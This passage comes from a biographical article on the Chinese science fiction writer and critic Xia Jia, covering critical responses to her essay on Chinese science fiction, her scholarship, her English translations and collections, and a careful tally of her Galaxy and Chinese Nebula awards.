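Other writers on the period broadly support the connection between science fiction and the nation. The literary scholar Jing Jiang attributes the genre's rapid rise at the end of the Qing dynasty to the meeting of two discussions, one about science and the nation and the other about fiction and the nation. Jiang, too, finds an obsessive concern with China's fate in the genre. In *Narratives of modernization*, a short history, Liptak quotes Xia Jia's passage on the Chinese Dream alongside an account of Liang and Lu Xun.

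Most of the objections are to the question she agreed to answer. The Sixth Tone essay, which does not mention her, begins with the same question and argues that asking it assumes Chinese writers are interesting because they are Chinese. Conference organisers put four or five of them on one panel although they have little in common, which is like assuming that Arthur C. Clarke, Philip K. Dick and Margaret Atwood naturally belong together. Chinese officials encourage this when they promote successful novels as cultural exports, and some writers may be tempted to play up their Chineseness for the foreign market.

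Ken Liu is sceptical as well. In his introduction to *Invisible Planets*, which also contains her essay, he writes that he would not know what to compare Chinese science fiction with. He adds that if you asked a hundred American authors and critics to describe American science fiction, you would get a hundred answers.

Virginia Conn makes a more pointed criticism in *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction*, her introduction to a 2020 journal issue on China and the future. She cites Xia Jia as an example of an author who still gives Chinese science fiction the mission of educating Western readers. She connects this with unequal global power, in which translators have to explain Chinese history in long footnotes. "Mission" is too strong a word for the hopeful last paragraphs of Xia Jia's essay, which invite Western readers to learn from Chinese stories as Chinese readers have learned from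 Western ones. But Conn is right that the essay addresses Western readers and treats their interest as an opportunity.

### Iron cages and multitudes

Four of Xia Jia's publications listed on Xi'an Jiaotong University's Chinese page carry the label "authoritative journal", a mark of high standing in Chinese academic assessment. They include her 2015 interview with Liu Cixin and a 2017 article in *Literary Review* on "The Cold Equations" and what she calls the "iron cage dilemma" in contemporary Chinese science fiction.

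"The Cold Equations" is a 1954 story by the American writer Tom Godwin. A pilot is carrying medicine to a distant planet in a small ship with only enough fuel for its planned weight. He finds a girl who hid on board to visit her brother. With her weight the ship will crash, and the sick people waiting for the medicine will die too, so she has to go out of the airlock. Fans have argued about the story for decades. Some admire its honesty about physics, while others object that the author, or the people who planned the flight with no margin for error, made the death necessary.

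"Iron cage" is the usual English version of a phrase by the sociologist Max Weber, who feared that people would end up trapped by the calculation and efficiency they had adopted for their own purposes. Xia Jia had already used the term in the title of a 2016 article on Liu Cixin's "sense of wonder". In the Cigarini interview, she comes closest to the problem when she explains the ghosts in her own fiction. She uses such stories to picture how some unimaginable power might break the world's "cold rules".

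Another 2016 publication is about the digital revolution in Chinese science fiction. Its Chinese title also describes a movement from "people" to "multitude", which the English title leaves out. In the political theory of the philosophers Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, a "people" has a single will that a state can claim to represent, while a "multitude" consists of many different individuals who can act together without becoming one. The contrast is sensitive in China because the state rules in the name of "the people".

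She also contributed a chapter to a 2016 volume on Wang Jinkang, an engineer who became one of China's leading science fiction writers and often writes about genetically altered humans. Her chapter discusses the cultural politics of his work. Its title refers to a "transhuman dilemma" and a "God with yellow skin", so her subject includes race and nation as well as biology.

### *Coordinates of the Future* and later work

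In 2019 Shanghai Literature and Art Publishing House published *Coordinates of the Future*, her first academic book. Its Chinese subtitle describes it as a collection of essays on Chinese science fiction in the age of globalisation, though the festival's English text calls it an anthology and the university's English page calls it a monograph.

Xia Jia edited an anthology of stories, *寂寞的伏兵* (2017), whose title means roughly "the lonely ambush". The phrase comes from the writer Fei Dao, who compared Chinese science fiction to a hidden army waiting where few people looked.

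It is unclear whether her full-length study of the years 1991 to 2012, the period her dissertation covers, has been published. The university's pages list it as forthcoming from Xi'an Jiaotong University Press, at about 350,000 Chinese characters. The festival says she has published her dissertation, but Urbanomic's later contributor note credits her with only one academic book, a collection. The study had probably not come out when she or her publisher wrote that note.

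The most recent article on the university's list is "Tomorrowland, Gernsback Continuum, Fields of Gold" (2021). The second part of the title is also the title of a William Gibson story about a man who has visions of the future that people imagined in the 1930s. The page is out of date, so she may well have published more since.

### Women writers, and a critic of her own field

As a critic, Xia Jia still considers "female science fiction" a tricky term, though she has come to see some advantage in a marginal position. She told Cigarini that women in the genre tend to receive one of two compliments. Critics praise a story either for being so hard and grand that it does not feel like a woman's work or for its outstanding feminine qualities, and in both cases they treat men's writing as the standard.

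She said that the number of women writing science fiction in China had grown dramatically over three decades, and that their styles had become so varied that stereotyped "female characteristics" were increasingly hard to find. Women also had leading roles in publishing, research and fandom, she said. She gave no figures, though her point about variety does not need them. She would like critics to judge these contributions without discrimination, and hopes that people will one day stop asking how a girl can read or write science fiction.

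Xia Jia is both a researcher and a subject of research in this small field. She has reviewed other writers of her generation, interviewed Liu Cixin, and written part of a history of the 1990s, the decade before her first story. Being an insider gives her knowledge that an outsider would struggle to get, but it also makes it harder for her to criticize colleagues and friends harshly.

Some of her criticism also appears in her fiction. In "The AI Story Is Not Done", Xia describes a familiar science fiction formula. At the critical moment in a crisis, a vital message arrives by radio, wormhole or telepathy. It reaches the right person, who understands it correctly and presses the right button. In the story itself, the people around the narrator hoard food, talk about the end of the world and line up for another test.

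## Translation into English and awards

Xia Jia's fiction first reached English readers in February 2012, when the American online magazine *Clarkesworld* published Ken Liu's translation of "A Hundred Ghosts Parade Tonight", a more mature story than her debut, "The Demon-Enslaving Flask". Linda Rui Feng's translation of the debut appeared later that year, eight years after the original, in *Renditions*, a Hong Kong journal of Chinese literature in English. It was in a double issue on Chinese science fiction for spring and autumn 2012, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates to November. The journal's author note misprinted the second character of her pen name, replacing 笳, a reed pipe, with 茄, which usually means aubergine.

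*Clarkesworld* became her main outlet in English and went on to publish "Spring Festival" (September 2014), "Tongtong's Summer" (December 2014), "If on a Winter's Night a Traveler" (November 2015) and "Goodnight, Melancholy" (March 2017). The book database Author Wars lists two more stories, "The Psychology Game" (October 2017) and "Tick-Tock" (May 2019), which are missing from her university's lists. In early 2015 she also had stories in *Terraform*, an online fiction magazine from Vice, and in *Pathlight*, a magazine of new Chinese writing in English.

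Xi'an Jiaotong University's Chinese staff page lists ten English publications of her fiction up to March 2017, covering her first five years of publication in English. Liu translated eight of them, Feng translated one, and Xia Jia wrote the other, "Let's Have a Talk", in English.

Liu also put her work in his anthologies. *Invisible Planets* (2016) has three of her stories ("A Hundred Ghosts Parade Tonight", "Tongtong's Summer" and "Night Journey of the Dragon-Horse") and her essay on what makes Chinese science fiction Chinese. Its successor, *Broken Stars* (2019), includes "Goodnight, Melancholy". According to the Science Fiction Awards Database, editors reprinted "A Hundred Ghosts Parade Tonight" in four anthologies between 2013 and 2017, more than any of her other stories.

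Some of her later stories were translated into English before they were published in Chinese. Xia Jia wrote "Tongtong's Summer" for *Upgraded*, an anthology about cyborgs edited by Neil Clarke, who also edits *Clarkesworld*. Liu wrote in *Xia Jia Wins an Honorable Mention in SFF Translation Awards* (August 2013) that he had cried while translating the story. The Chinese text came out in March 2014. "The Monk of Lingyin Temple", part of the Chinese Encyclopedia, appeared in Liu's translation in *Entanglements* (2020), an MIT Press anthology edited by Sheila Williams. Author Wars dates the Chinese version to 2021.

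*Nature* published "Let's Have a Talk" in June 2015. The journal's illustration for the story had shown the narrator as a man, and the journal corrected it. In her 2026 lecture at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, Xia Jia called the correction "a small victory" and said that the default hero of science fiction should not always be male.

### Translating "Spring Festival"

"Spring Festival" is the best-documented example of how Liu and Xia Jia worked together. The Chinese original consists of six very short stories. In her interview with Cigarini, Xia Jia explained what Liu changed and why.

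Liu translated the story in a plain, humorous style, as if the narrator were passing on news about relatives and neighbours. Xia Jia thought this captured the bittersweet mood of the holiday. Liu worried that the story was too long for an ordinary magazine and suggested cutting one of its six episodes, which is why the *Clarkesworld* version has five.

The story's Chinese title gives the year as 2044. Liu advised against such a precise date because it implied a prediction, and the English title became "Spring Festival: Happiness, Anger, Love, Sorrow, Joy". Xia Jia told Cigarini that she prefers it to her own. In the account of her 2026 lecture, dropping the year sounds like her own decision, and she adds that the future changes every year. The interview is better evidence for who suggested the change, because it is earlier and she co-signed it.

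The episode was cut for length, a commercial decision, and the magazine's readers could not have known it was missing. Xia Jia may have restored it later. Her English collection opens with a version called "Six Views of a Spring Festival", also translated by Liu. The number in the new title suggests that the sixth episode is back, which would explain why the earlier title, which listed five emotions, was changed.

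### *A Summer Beyond Your Reach*

The collection, *A Summer Beyond Your Reach*, began as a Kickstarter project by *Clarkesworld* magazine, according to The Verge's *Clarkesworld Magazine is launching a dedicated translation imprint*. *Clarkesworld* already had a partnership with Storycom, a Chinese company that sells stories to foreign publications. The new imprint, Clarkesworld Books, belongs to Wyrm Publishing and specialises in translated short fiction, published as collections, anthologies and single novellas.

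Sources give different years for *A Summer Beyond Your Reach* because its editions came out at different times. Big Sky Library, an online catalogue, dates the ebook to April 2020. The bookseller Blackwell's dates the paperback to 3 August 2021. The hardcover followed in 2022, according to Author Wars, which takes its date from an email telling Kickstarter backers that their copies had shipped. Xi'an Jiaotong University and Urbanomic therefore give 2020, the ebook's year, while The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives 2021, the paperback's.

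In June 2015, Future Fiction published *Spring Festival*, an ebook of three Xia Jia stories translated by Ken Liu: the title story, "Tongtong's Summer" and "A Hundred Ghosts Parade Tonight". Clarkesworld Books calls the later *A Summer Beyond Your Reach* her first collection in English, which is true of full-length books.

The 2020 book contains fourteen stories and an introduction by Liu. Its other translators include Carmen Yiling Yan, who translated "A Time Beyond Your Reach", and Rebecca Kuang, who translated "Duet of Love", in which scientists have learned to switch love on and off in the brain. Publishers Weekly's short review, *A Summer Beyond Your Reach* (2021), called the collection thought-provoking and recommended it to science fiction fans who appreciate Chinese culture. Most of the review summarises plots, so it is better evidence that the American book trade noticed her than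 of what critics thought.

In *A Summer Beyond Your Reach, Xia Jia*, a review on a personal website, lleullawgyffes singled out Yan's translations for praise and ranked "A Time Beyond Your Reach" and "Eternal Summer Dream" close to "A Hundred Ghosts Parade Tonight". The reviewer found it strange that the book left out "A Hundred Ghosts Parade Tonight", since *Clarkesworld* had published it. The reviewer found the few footnotes, such as one explaining who the poet Qu Yuan was, mostly helpful but would have preferred endnotes.

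The collection also omits "Goodnight, Melancholy" and "If on a Winter's Night a Traveler", so it gives English readers little idea of the Chinese Encyclopedia.

In his introduction, Liu writes that Xia Jia has found a way to convey "the psychological truth of being Chinese at this moment". He thinks realism often fails to capture a country that is both very young and very old, and that her mixture of magic and science succeeds. This is a much bigger claim than he made in *Invisible Planets*, where he refused to generalise about Chinese science fiction. He is also her friend and main translator, and publishers use introductions to sell books. The claim suits "Spring Festival" and "Tongtong's Summer" better than it suits a love story about an immortal and a time traveller.

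### Translator and editor

Xia Jia has translated Liu in return. By August 2013 she had translated his "The Man Who Ended History" into Chinese. That month he called her a skilled translator and said he thought her version was better than his original in many ways. Liu reads Chinese and translates from it, so his praise carries more weight than an author's praise for a translator usually does. Xia Jia told Cigarini that they wrote to each other at length about details and strategies. She thinks it worked because each of them writes well enough in their own language to interpret the other.

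As part of her academic work, she also co-translated *Science Fiction Film*, a study by the American scholar J. P. Telotte. Both of her university pages list the Chinese edition, about 200,000 characters long, as forthcoming.

Xia Jia edited *New Voices in Chinese Science Fiction* (Clarkesworld Books, 2022) with Neil Clarke and the writer Regina Kanyu Wang, choosing work by writers who had never appeared in English before. Author Wars credits the introduction to her. Ten years earlier, she had depended on a translator and a magazine editor to choose her own work. In her 2026 lecture on what she called "invisible" Chinese science fiction, she said she hoped more readers would discover work that few people had translated.

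### Counting the Galaxy Awards

Biographical notes credit Xia Jia with seven or eight Galaxy Awards and six Chinese Nebula Awards. Both prizes have several grades, and the notes usually count every grade as a win. The table gives the year each Galaxy Award covers and the year of each Chinese Nebula ceremony.

| Year | Work | Prize | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | "The Demon-Enslaving Flask" | Galaxy | Best New Writer |
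| 2005 | "Carmen" | Galaxy | Readers' nomination |
| 2008 | "Eternal Summer Dream" | Galaxy | Honourable mention |
| 2010 | "A Hundred Ghosts Parade Tonight" | Galaxy | Honourable mention |
| 2011 | "To Kill a Science Fiction Writer" | Galaxy | Readers' nomination |
| 2011 | "A Hundred Ghosts Parade Tonight" | Chinese Nebula | Silver |
| 2012 | "To Kill a Science Fiction Writer" | Chinese Nebula | Silver |
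| 2014 | "Spring Festival" | Chinese Nebula | Silver, short story |
| 2015 | "Dark Room" | Chinese Nebula | Silver, short story |
| 2015 | "Chinese Science Fiction in the 'Post-Three-Body Age'" | Chinese Nebula | Silver, criticism |
| 2015 | "Goodnight, Melancholy" | Galaxy | Best Short Story |
| 2016 | "Iron Moon" | Galaxy | Best Short Story |
| 2016 | "A Time Beyond Your Reach" | Chinese Nebula | Third prize, film idea |
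| 2023 | *History of Chinese Science Fiction in the 20th Century* (six authors) | Chinese Nebula | Winner, non-fiction |

Xia Jia has received seven Galaxy honours: three full prizes, one for a new writer and two for short stories, and four lower grades. *Renditions* wrote in its author note that she "won" the award in 2008 with "Eternal Summer Dream", but the story had received an honourable mention.

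The two short story prizes are the best documented. Xi'an Jiaotong University's Chinese page records both, with ceremonies in September 2016 and November 2017. *2017 Galaxy Awards* (2017), from the American trade magazine Locus, confirms the second, listing "Iron Moon" as one of three winners for best short story, alongside stories by He Xi and Gu Shi. Members of the public vote, but the editors of *Science Fiction World* make the final decision, and each winning short story earns 10,000 yuan. "Iron Moon" had first appeared in the literary journal *Jintian*, so the editors were not simply rewarding their own contributor.

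The eighth award is harder to find. The University of Leeds author page *October 2019* (2019), using a biography from her English collection, called her a seven-time winner, which matches the table. Urbanomic and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University later counted eight. If all these counts are correct, she won the eighth after October 2019.

Three later rounds can be ruled out for her fiction. She is not among the winning authors in Locus' *2019 Galaxy and Morningstar Awards* (2019), which covers the thirtieth round, or the short fiction winners in Amazing Stories' *Results of the 31st Galaxy Award Announced*. She is also not among the fiction winners of the thirty-sixth round, in September 2025, as reported by Xinmin Evening News (2025). The thirty-seventh round took place after the 2026 lecture, so only the thirty-second to the thirty-fifth remain possible. The Chinese text of "The Monk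 of Lingyin Temple" dates from this period and is a plausible candidate, but this is a guess. Unless a list of winners naming her is found, the evidence supports a count of seven.

### Counting the Chinese Nebula Awards

The six Chinese Nebula Awards usually credited to Xia Jia are four silvers for stories, a silver for an essay and a third prize for a film idea. None of these was the top prize. In 2015, for example, Chen Qiufan's "Coming of the Light" won best short story, according to Amazing Stories' *Updates on the Chinese Nebula Awards and the Coordinates Awards*, while Xia Jia's "Dark Room" took a silver.

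In its notice of the 2026 lecture, Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University says instead that she had been shortlisted for the award four times. The two figures are probably compatible. File 770's *2021 Xingyun Awards for Chinese Science Fiction* labels the winners "Golden Award" and all the other finalists "Silver Award". If the organisers used the same system in earlier years, her four silvers for fiction were four shortlistings. The university would then have left out the essay and the film idea, which are not stories.

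Sources also disagree on some of the dates. Many lists place the silver for "Spring Festival" in 2013, at the fourth awards, but Xi'an Jiaotong University gives October 2014 and the fifth. The university's date is more likely to be right, since it is the closer record and the story only came out in 2013. The silvers for "A Hundred Ghosts Parade Tonight" and "To Kill a Science Fiction Writer" are often listed under 2010 and 2011, when the stories were published. But the stories won in the second and third rounds of an award that began in 2010 and reached its sixth round in 2015, so the ceremonies were in 2011 and 2012.

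The six also leave out her only top prize from the Chinese Nebula Awards, so a count of everything she has received from them should be seven. Locus' *2023 Xingyun Awards Winners* (2023) lists *History of Chinese Science Fiction in the 20th Century* as the best non-fiction work, with Wang Yao as one of its six authors. Peking University Press published this state-funded history, for which she took on the chapter on the 1990s. The win is easy to miss because she shared it with five colleagues and a search for Xia Jia would not find it.

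### Smaller prizes and the Hugo vote

Xi'an Jiaotong University's Chinese page lists two more prizes for stories, both from 2015. "Tick-Tock" won the August round of the SFComet competition, and in September "Tongtong's Summer" received a merit prize in the short fiction section of the first Coordinates Awards, another Chinese science fiction prize.

Her recognition in English has been more modest. In 2013 "A Hundred Ghosts Parade Tonight" received an honourable mention in the short form category of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Translation Awards, which recognised both her story and Liu's translation. It also came thirty-first among short stories in that year's Locus Awards, which readers of Locus magazine vote on.

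Xia Jia came closest to a major American prize with the Hugo Awards, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on. In her 2026 lecture, she said that "Spring Festival" received 42 nominating votes in 2015, the year *The Three-Body Problem* won Best Novel. The number pleased her because it is the answer to life, the universe and everything in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

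The figure of 42 votes comes from her own account. LibraryThing, a book cataloguing site, lists her as a contributor to *The Long List Anthology* (2015), which collects stories from that year's Hugo nomination list. This supports her claim to have been on the longer list, but not the number of votes. According to the university's report of the lecture, the story also narrowly missed the final ballot. That is doubtful, because organised voting campaigns filled most of the short fiction places in 2015 and raised the number of votes a story needed. The report also calls "Spring Festival" a novella, though the Chinese Nebula results list it as a short story.
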